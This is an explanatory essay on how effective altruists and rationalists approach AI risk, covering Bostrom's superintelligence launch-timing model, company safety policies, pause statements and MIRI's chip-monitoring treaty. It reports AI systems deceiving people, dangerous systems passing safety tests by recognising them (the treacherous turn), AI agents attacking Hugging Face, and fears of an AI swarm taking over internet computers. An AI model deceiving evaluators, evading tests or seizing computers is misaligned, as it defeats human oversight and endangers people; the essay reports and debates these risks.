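A bigger problem with the comparison is that the savings and the emissions come largely from different systems. The IEA explains that models for running factories or power grids typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the largest general-purpose models. Engineers increasingly use general models alongside the small ones, but people could probably have most of the savings without most of the new data centres, and building more data centres won't by itself produce the savings. The small models are also narrow tools, like AlphaFold, so these savings don't depend on building a superintelligence.

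Data centres might help the climate indirectly by creating demand for new kinds of clean power. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025. By the end of that year, data-centre operators had provisional deals for 45 gigawatts from small nuclear reactors, up from 25 a year earlier. The IEA doesn't expect the first of these reactors before about 2030. But some developers who can't get a grid connection soon enough are building their own gas plants, mostly in the United States.

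### What EA-linked groups fund

Groups linked to effective altruism give money to climate work, but they spend hardly any of it on using AI to slow climate change. Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give to charity, runs a Climate Fund that 80,000 Hours once described as Giving What We Can's top suggestion for climate donors. The fund has received more than $178 million in six years, including $60 million from an anonymous donor in 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years* (2026). It invested about $40 million in 2025 and planned to invest at least as much in 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025).

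Much of the money goes to politics. The fund's manager, Johannes Ackva, pays for efforts to win conservative support for clean energy in the United States, Europe and Japan. He also funds research at Tsinghua University in Beijing on replacing the boilers of Chinese coal plants with low-carbon sources of heat, such as nuclear reactors. When Founders Pledge described this work in 2026, it mentioned AI only as a danger, in a line about a separate fund for catastrophic risks.

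Giving Green, which recommends climate charities much as GiveWell recommends health charities, directed $26.9 million in 2025. Giving Green's *High-Impact Climate Donations in 2026* (2026) listed food, steel, cement, carbon removal and electricity in poorer countries among its priorities for the next year. Giving Green treats AI mainly as a source of demand for electricity. Giving Green (2025) named AI data centres as one reason American grid capacity must nearly double by 2050. It has also supported the Federation of American Scientists, whose staff work on the energy and environmental effects of AI.

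Members argue about other parts of this giving. Giving Green replied to *Nuclear power advocacy an EA climate philanthropy mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that most of its planned grants for 2025 and 2026 were for food, heavy industry, aviation and shipping.

### Permits, politics and money

The main objection to this hope is that permits, politics and a lack of capital hold back clean energy more than a lack of ideas does, and these funders' choices fit that objection. Ackva, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust to Risk*, criticize climate groups for investing too little outside progressive circles and for overestimating support for climate policy. Money is short where it would do a lot of good. Stern and colleagues note that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean-energy investment in 2023. Amodei accepts that technology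 isn't the only obstacle, and he cites nuclear power as a technology that political decisions have held back.

He replies that cheaper technology changes the politics. A government that won't pay extra to cut emissions may still buy solar panels if they are the cheapest source of power. Founders Pledge reports that when the war in Iran disrupted fuel supplies in 2026, Asian countries took up renewables and electric cars much faster, mainly to make their energy supply more secure. They also relied more on their own coal.

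Adam Jermyn argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that work on new climate technology may be more neglected than total climate spending suggests, because most of that money goes to deploying existing technology. Stern and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage.

The objection is strongest for electricity. Stern's team expects AI to make almost no difference to how many people choose solar and wind power, because both are already cheap and attractive. Better inventions won't much help a solar farm waiting for a permit, a loan or a grid connection, though AI might help lenders judge the risks of projects in poor countries. Amodei's reply works better for steel, cement, aviation and meat, where the clean version usually costs more or is less appealing. An invention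 could change that, but companies build steel and cement plants to last decades, so many owners would keep using old plants long after a cheaper clean process existed.

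## Weighing cures against the risk of extinction

If superintelligence might either end ageing or kill everyone, a person who wants to keep living has reasons both to hurry it and to delay it. About 62 million people die every year, and a successful superintelligence might save most of them, but one that went wrong could kill all eight billion people now alive.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to calculate the best time to launch superintelligence. He takes the person-affecting view, so he leaves out the future generations on which his argument in "Astronomical Waste" depended. He answers Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, by saying that everyone will also die if nobody does. He compares building it to risky heart surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease anyway.

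His figures assume that an aligned superintelligence could restore old people to youthful health. If it couldn't, most of the case for hurrying would disappear.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. He also assumes that medicine developed with superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average, and most would die in accidents.

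Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97%

The highest risk worth taking depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, a risk of extinction x would be worth taking if (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so the limit would be 33%.

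The general form also allows for a change in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

- m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, here 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.
- q₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
- q₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise from 33% to 67% for the 60-year life, but only from 97.1% to 98.6% for the 1,400-year life.

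Some readers thought Bostrom considered a 97% risk acceptable. He replied that the figure is only the threshold below which a launch would increase life expectancy, and that the simple model leaves out many important considerations. The model also omits the most obvious alternative, waiting until the technology is safer.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's next model, the risk starts at p₀ and safety work removes a fixed fraction of it, *g*, every year. He turns this into a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g), so the risk after *t* years is p₀e^(−rt). The wait that gives people now alive the longest expected lives is:

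t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose that a launch today would carry a 50% risk and that researchers can remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Then r is 0.105, and the best wait is:

t = (1 ÷ 0.105) × ln[0.5 × (0.025 + 0.105) ÷ (0.025 − 0.0007)] = about 9.4 years

The same assumptions give these results for other waits:

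| Wait | Risk at launch | People now alive who live to see the launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 5 years | 30% | 88% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 |
| 20 years | 6% | 61% | 813 |
| 40 years | 0.7% | 37% | 537 |

The first year of waiting cuts the risk by five percentage points, while only about 2.5% of people die. Once the risk has fallen to 19%, another year would cut it by about two points. But the 2.5% of people who died that year would lose their 81% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about two points. After that, waiting does more harm than good.

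Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. With the same 50% risk at the start, the best waits are:

| Risk removed each year | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

The best launch date is latest when researchers reduce the risk at a moderate rate, or when the risk starts very high. If they remove only 1% of the risk a year, people die faster than the launch gets safer, and if they remove 90% a year, the work is nearly finished after two years. With no safety progress at all, launching immediately is better under the formula even at a 95% risk, because a 5% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 70 years, compared with 40 years without a launch.

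The answer hardly depends on the figure of 1,400 years. If people could expect to live for a million years after a successful launch, the best wait in the worked example would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1. The longer people could expect to live after a successful launch, the more they would lose by dying before it, but they would also lose more if the launch failed.

The assumed death rate matters much more. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, starting now. The actual rate is about 0.8%, or 62 million deaths a year among eight billion people, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. Using 0.8% roughly doubles the best wait, to about 19 years, and lowers the risk at launch to about 6%. This overcorrects a little, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so,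 the constant 2.5% rate makes short delays look much deadlier than they would be.

### Impatience and the value of extra years

Many people care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as the medium case, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. An expected 1,400 years is then worth only about 33 present years, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. In the choice between launching now and never, the highest risk worth taking falls to:

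1 − 18.2 ÷ 32.6 = 44%

A fairly ordinary discount rate cuts the 97% limit by more than half. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 72%. When the improvement is large enough, impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot. He represents this with a standard formula from economics, in which *x* is the discounted number of good years a person gets:

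u(x) = x^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

The higher γ is, the faster extra years lose value. He uses 0.26, a typical figure from research on how people value their health, which implies mild caution. A person with this γ would refuse the coin toss at even odds but accept it if the chance of doubling their life rose to just over 60%.

In the worked example, with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, adding these considerations one after another gives:

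| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Add a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Also make life after the launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Also let extra years lose value | 8.4 years | 21% |

The waits are all similar, which Bostrom takes as a sign that his result is robust. But in all four rows, the launch still has at least a 15% chance of killing everyone. The results also vary much more when safety progress is very slow. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 14 years without discounting and 76 years with it.

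### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far the risk has fallen at a constant pace. Bostrom expects safety work to speed up sharply once developers have a finished but unreleased system to study, because they could test the system itself and use its abilities in their work. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easier problems.

One of his scenarios starts with a 50% risk and five years to go before anyone can build the system:

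| Stage | Length | Risk removed, as a yearly rate | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
| First months with the system | 0.3 years | 70% | 27% |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% | 20% |
| The next stage | 5 years | 5% | 16% |

The best policy here is to pause for 1.3 years after the system exists and then release it. Those 1.3 years remove more risk than the five years before them. If developers could finish the system immediately, Bostrom calculates that they should skip the first stage, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a 26% risk. His summary of this advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means building the system quickly and then pausing before release.

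The advice depends on rates he chose for illustration. Nobody has measured how quickly people could make a superintelligence safe after building it. The advice also assumes that developers can study the system without losing control of it, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

Bostrom adds safety tests in another version. Nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, but a system with an 80% risk, for example, fails each test 80% of the time. Developers launch sooner after a series of passes and wait longer after failures. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. This version leaves out the treacherous turn. If the most dangerous systems recognised the tests and passed them, developers following this policy would launch those systems early.

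A pause also needs someone able to carry it out. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to make its system safer, since that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts today's leads at a few months, which is shorter than the pause in his example. Governments could enforce a longer pause, though he worries that a badly designed one would drive work to less careful developers or become permanent. He also warns that if chips kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively when it ended.

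Progress in medicine would strengthen the case for waiting, because fewer people would die during a pause. For a finished system that carries an 80% risk, Bostrom calculates that the best pause is 6.3 years. If other treatments had already cut death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 with a discount rate of 1.5%. He doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, even though they could change his answer more than almost anything else.

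### Why wealth is a weaker reason than longer life

The economist Charles Jones asked a related question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In Bostrom's summary, Jones imagines a planner who must decide when to switch off AI that makes people richer but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

A simple version with round numbers shows why. Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the extra 10% is worth more than a 1% chance of losing everything. That stops being true when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption:

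0.10 = 0.01 × 10

As people get richer, they value another year of life more highly relative to another purchase. How soon they reach the factor of ten depends on γ, which here measures how fast extra consumption loses value.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | How long to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same benefit (γ = 1) | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
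| Each doubling adds half as much as the last (γ = 2) | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |

A planner with γ = 1 would accept a one in three chance of extinction, while a planner with γ = 2 would stop after a few years, because people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming enormously rich. Neither planner would start if the yearly risk were 2%, since a year of life is already worth more than five times a year's consumption.

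Jones's planner will accept far more risk if AI also lowers death rates than if it only makes people richer, because a person who has everything money can buy may still badly want another healthy decade. The case for accepting the risks of superintelligence therefore depends mainly on the hope of longer lives.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner were more cautious in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which compares outcomes ranging from extinction to extreme abundance. They found that even a small chance of extinction justifies spending heavily on AI safety, and that in some cases people would be better off not developing transformative AI at all.

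Bostrom treats the pace of safety work as given, so he doesn't consider spending more to speed it up, but his formula shows how valuable that could be. In the worked example, if researchers removed 20% of the risk each year instead of 10%, the best wait before launch would fall from 9.4 years to 7.3, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%. People who want an early launch and people who want a safe one therefore both have reason to fund faster safety work.

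### Children, consent and the end of the world

Many LessWrong readers objected to what the calculation leaves out. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Bostrom's post that ordinary people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. He said the surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes and lets a planner decide when to operate.

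Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as possibly one part of a sensible moral outlook, not the whole truth, and wants to know what follows from it. He agreed that parents may want a later launch for their children's sake, but said adult children may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He expects the two to roughly cancel out.

That answer works only for relatives who are already alive. A couple who hope for grandchildren would never have them if humanity went extinct, and no elderly parent's interest cancels that loss. The couple are alive now, so even someone who cares only about the wishes of living people should count their hope.

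Another commenter went further and called it sociopathic to base society's decisions on a view that is indifferent to extinction as long as the living do well. The commenter argued that earlier generations, had they reasoned this way, would have risked humanity's survival for slim chances of immortality. The commenter also predicted that nearly all politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily, even though nobody now alive would die sooner.

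Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on the comfort of today's citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, and leave large debts to their successors. Another participant in the discussion cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked most directly. This evidence shows that people give future generations much less weight than longtermists do, but not that they give them no weight, which is what Bostrom's model assumes.

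Haggstrom was angry that a founder of longtermism published this analysis first and left the one about future generations for later. He expects policymakers to read it as advice to hurry, whatever disclaimers it contains. He also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for a thousand-year life, and would find the question absurd.

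Haggstrom's main objection is that nobody has asked the people who would be put at risk. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a permanent ban, but wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom, replying to Kulveit, said that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it.

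That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a company the right to act on the result. Bostrom's own reasoning strengthens the case for seeking consent, because the best launch date differs from person to person. Under the assumptions of the worked example, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. Sick and poor people also have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch. A single launch date would force some people to take a risk that is bad for them even under the model's assumptions.

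The model also treats death as the worst possible result. Some LessWrong commenters feared that a few powerful people might use an obedient superintelligence to dominate or torture everyone else forever. If that is a real possibility, the case for waiting is stronger. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case a given risk of losing control would result in fewer deaths than his figures imply.

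### Whether a pause harms people now alive

Matthew Barnett, the Mechanize co-founder who wants AI built quickly, welcomed the paper. He believes a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people, including LessWrong readers and their parents, by delaying medical progress. He thinks the community avoids acknowledging this harm because doing so is uncomfortable.

One reader replied that failing to save someone isn't the same as harming them. A scientist who retires a year before finding a cure hasn't killed the patients who needed it. Barnett answered that a government enforcing a pause would be more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. His comparison fits a case where the operation endangers only the patient. If the operation might also kill everyone else in the hospital, stopping the surgeon could be right even though the patient dies.

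The size of the risk decides most of this dispute. If superintelligence could prevent every death, a year's delay would cost about 62 million lives, or 0.8% of the people now alive. Counting only deaths, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Suppose again that researchers can remove a tenth of the risk each year:

| Risk if people launch now | Cut in risk from the first year's delay | Lives saved | Lives lost to the delay |
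|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 400 million | 62 million |
| 10% | 1 point | 80 million | 62 million |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 8 million | 62 million |

Barnett acknowledges that his case for developing AI quickly depends largely on the risk of extinction being low. His argument should persuade someone who puts that risk at 1%, but not someone who puts it at 50%.

He also separately objects to longtermism. If there are enough possible future people, the interests of everyone now alive count for almost nothing by comparison, and he finds any moral view with that result ghastly. Bostrom's paper shows that a person can reject longtermism and still have good reason to wait, as long as the risk is high and falling.

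### How counting future people reverses the answer

On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths are a weaker reason against waiting. They are still bad, but new people are born and humanity keeps its future. The main threat to that future from waiting is that another danger, such as an engineered pandemic, could end civilisation before anyone launches a superintelligence.

Bostrom cites a model of this kind that D. Binder published in 2021. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work reduces the danger from AI by only as much as a year of other dangers adds. If *h* is the yearly risk of extinction from everything else, people should wait until the risk from launching has fallen to:

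h ÷ (h + r)

Suppose that *h* is 0.1% a year, a little more than Ord's estimates imply, and that the risk from AI again starts at 50%.

| Risk removed each year | Best launch for people now alive | Best launch for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | After 9.4 years, at a 19% risk | After 38 years, at a 0.9% risk |
| 1% | Immediately, at a 50% risk | After 170 years, at a 9% risk |

The difference is especially large when safety progress is slow. Someone who counts only people alive today would launch at once, because most of them would die before the risk fell much, while someone who wants humanity to survive would wait for generations.

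The impersonal view doesn't necessarily favour a permanent ban, since the other dangers keep adding up and a safe superintelligence might reduce them.

Many people would give some weight to both views, and even a little concern for the future can change the decision. In the first worked example, waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 lowers the life expectancy of people alive today by about 11%, from 910 years to 813, but it also reduces the chance that the launch ends human history from 19% to 6%.

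## Build, slow down or stop: what the communities do about it

Effective altruists and rationalists who agree that superintelligence could kill everyone disagree about what to do. Some have founded or joined AI companies so that careful people would build it first. Others want all AI companies to slow down while safety research catches up, and a smaller group wants governments to ban superintelligence by treaty.

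### Building it first

The case for building starts from the belief that somebody will create superintelligence no matter what those worried about it do. Safety-minded staff at AI companies often say progress is inevitable and they are the best people to make it safe, according to Huang and Isaac's *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. They can also study the most capable systems from the inside. Dario Amodei hopes a careful company with strong sales will make its rivals compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

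Open Philanthropy tried to gain influence over OpenAI with a $30 million grant in 2017. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, and the funder said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The grant made up more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million in total donations that OpenAI later reported. It soon mattered much less, because Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

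The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021 (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to MIRI, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. In 2022 FTX supplied about $500 million of a $580 million round. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion. Anthropic set up a trust whose members own no shares in the company but can appoint some of its directors. The first trustees included Christiano and Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism.

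Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst who has followed the rationalists since at least 2013, makes the stronger claim in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that the household of Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei "controls Anthropic". That is an exaggeration. She is its president and one of seven founders, but the company has a board and other large shareholders, and Karnofsky didn't work there until 2025.

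Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but at first held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway, so Anthropic's restraint had delayed it by a few months at most.

### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

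Two of the four had clear ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner, who joined the board after Karnofsky left in 2021, had once worked for Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

The directors' motives are harder to establish. Landau-Taylor describes the dismissal as a failed attempt by "AI Doomers" and suggests that Toner may have instigated it. But Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. In a review that OpenAI commissioned after Altman's return, lawyers concluded in 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. That review isn't fully independent, but Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced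 Altman, also said that the directors had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

Whatever the motive, the episode weakened the case for building first. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but couldn't enforce the decision when the staff and the main investor opposed it. A board that wanted to halt a dangerous project would probably face the same resistance.

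### Promises to stop at a threshold

Safety policies tied to capability thresholds were meant to settle such decisions before the pressure arrived. METR, which began as a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, promoted the idea in September 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that month. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions. In the original design:

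1. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon.
2. It decides in advance which safeguards a model with that ability would need.
3. It tests new models for the ability at regular intervals.
4. If a model has the ability and the safeguards aren't ready, the company stops training or deploying it until they are.

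In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had safeguards ready, so it didn't have to pause. It released the model with filters against requests for such help and tighter protection against theft of the model.

The policies appealed to people who preferred a pause but thought it unattainable. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that if everyone saw things as he did, the world would probably pause AI development and require a strong case for safety before resuming. Other members thought people with such views were misleading the public by asking for less than they wanted, and making it harder for others to call openly for a halt.

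In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. According to Foxxe Labs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*, Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if the company paused while "less careful actors plowed ahead".

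Anthropic's reasoning is sensible for a company acting alone, but it was just as sensible in 2023, when it made the promise. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, and Anthropic has now exempted itself from pausing in that case. Opponents of building first had predicted that a careful company would have to keep up with careless ones to have any influence, and that keeping up would gradually make it less careful.

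### Slowing everyone down

People who favour a general slowdown want to remove that pressure by having all the leading companies slow down together. They have tried to build support through public statements, though the signatories asked for very different things.

| Date | Statement | What the signatories asked for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute's pause letter | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk |
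| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety's statement | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of experts and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000 people |
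| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | US government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies |

The signatories of the 2023 pause letter also cited propaganda and lost jobs (The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*). No major company paused in response. Musk signed the letter and founded his own AI company the same year. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. The heads of the leading companies did sign the second statement, which didn't commit them to any action.

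"Pacing the Frontier" was unusual because the people building the most advanced systems wrote and signed it, as TNW's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out. Nearly half of the first 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, and 330 worked at OpenAI. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The statement asked for a way to slow AI development but did not specify when it should be used.

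Amodei answered that question six weeks later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow down now, for two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet. His plan has three parts:

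- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and training and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where competition law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Amodei suggested that these talks might cover a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself (Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

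Anthropic immediately committed to the first part, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with badges and laptops would make it much harder for a company to hide a broken promise. But Amodei would have them only check and report, so a company could still ignore their findings.

Amodei also explained why he saw little point in a pause in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous systems. Current models do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to pause once there is a capable system to study. It also partly answers Landau-Taylor's complaint that supporters of delay never say how going slower would lead to better decisions. Amodei's argument is about technical research,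 though, and a pause in 2023 could still have given governments time to train inspectors and negotiate before companies had invested so much.

OpenAI has slowed down somewhat on its own. In August 2026 it paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Both companies say they aren't stopping. Altman wrote that "when we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'" (Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*).

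Critics suspect the companies' motives. The investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving because a slowdown would protect the leaders just as competitors were catching up. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let leading developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This would suit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, but that doesn't make the danger less real. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. An agreement among rivals to limit their products may break competition law, so Amodei wants government help. Altman replied that companies could start on shared safety standards without waiting for an exemption (The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*).

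China is a more serious obstacle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). The objection depends on how far behind China would stay during a slowdown. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours (2026) replied in November that Chinese AI runs on American chips and that Washington can already cut off most of the supply. If she is right, the United States could slow down for a while, but probably not indefinitely, since China is building its own chip industry.

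### Stopping by treaty

MIRI's leaders think a slowdown would only postpone the disaster. They believe that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that a year or two of extra research won't change that. They also see little use in one company giving up. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that if Altman tried to close OpenAI, Microsoft and his colleagues might replace him, and that even if he succeeded, another company would carry on the work. MIRI's leaders therefore want a halt that covers every country.

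Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ computer operations. GPT-4, trained in 2022, probably took about 20 times as many. People could keep using existing AI systems.

The inspectors would mostly watch chips, because software is easy to copy and hide but large-scale training needs thousands of specialised processors. Very few companies can make them. Countries would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and inspectors would monitor how their owners used them. An H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so someone who hid 16 of them would need this long to reach the limit:

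10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = about 160 million seconds, or five years

A hidden cluster would need about 1,000 chips to exceed the limit within a month. Inspectors could look for one by tracing sales and electricity use, and governments could add satellite images, spies and rewards for whistleblowers. Countries that refused to comply would face sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks on their data centres.

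Better training methods would gradually undermine the limit. If the computation needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, as Epoch AI found for language models, then after five years a legal training run could do what takes 180 times as much computation today, or roughly nine times what was used to train GPT-4. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient methods. Inspectors would find this research much harder to detect, because a few people can do it without using much electricity.

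Yudkowsky would keep AI development halted until humans could be made far more intelligent, so that they could solve alignment without a fatal mistake. Landau-Taylor calculates that even on wildly optimistic assumptions this would take fifty years, with 25 to develop the technology and 25 for the children to grow up. He objects to decades of worldwide surveillance for the sake of an unproven danger. But he concedes that the plan would help if its premises were true, which he doesn't believe about any other political proposal from people worried about AI.

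No government has adopted the treaty, and MIRI admits that the political will doesn't exist yet. Countries have verified limits on nuclear weapons, but they have never had to monitor a technology that millions of businesses use every day. Support for a halt has spread beyond MIRI. David Krueger, the AI researcher who first suggested the one-sentence statement of May 2023, now says that regulation isn't enough and wants "an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" (The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*).

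### Whether they sped up what they feared

Landau-Taylor and The Economist both accuse the communities of hastening the technology they warned about. Much of the evidence is solid. Peter Thiel, an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met a founder of DeepMind at one of the institute's events and became DeepMind's first investor. Tallinn also invested early. Musk and Sutskever attended the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and helped to found OpenAI later that year. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI, partly by getting people like Altman interested in it. Amodei led the teams at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. From 2015, the organisers of EA Global invited the heads of AI companies to recruit there.

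The communities had some warning that publicity about AI might inspire people to build it faster. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, why publicity would help given this risk. By his account, both agreed that the risk existed, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh it.

The usual defence is that others would have built these systems anyway. Geoffrey Hinton's students showed the power of deep learning in 2012, and researchers at Google invented the design behind today's language models in 2017. Neither advance came from effective altruists or rationalists. Google, Meta and Chinese companies also had the money and staff to build larger versions of those models. The communities therefore probably did not bring AI forward by decades, but they could easily have brought it forward by a year or more, because OpenAI bet on larger models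 when richer companies hesitated.

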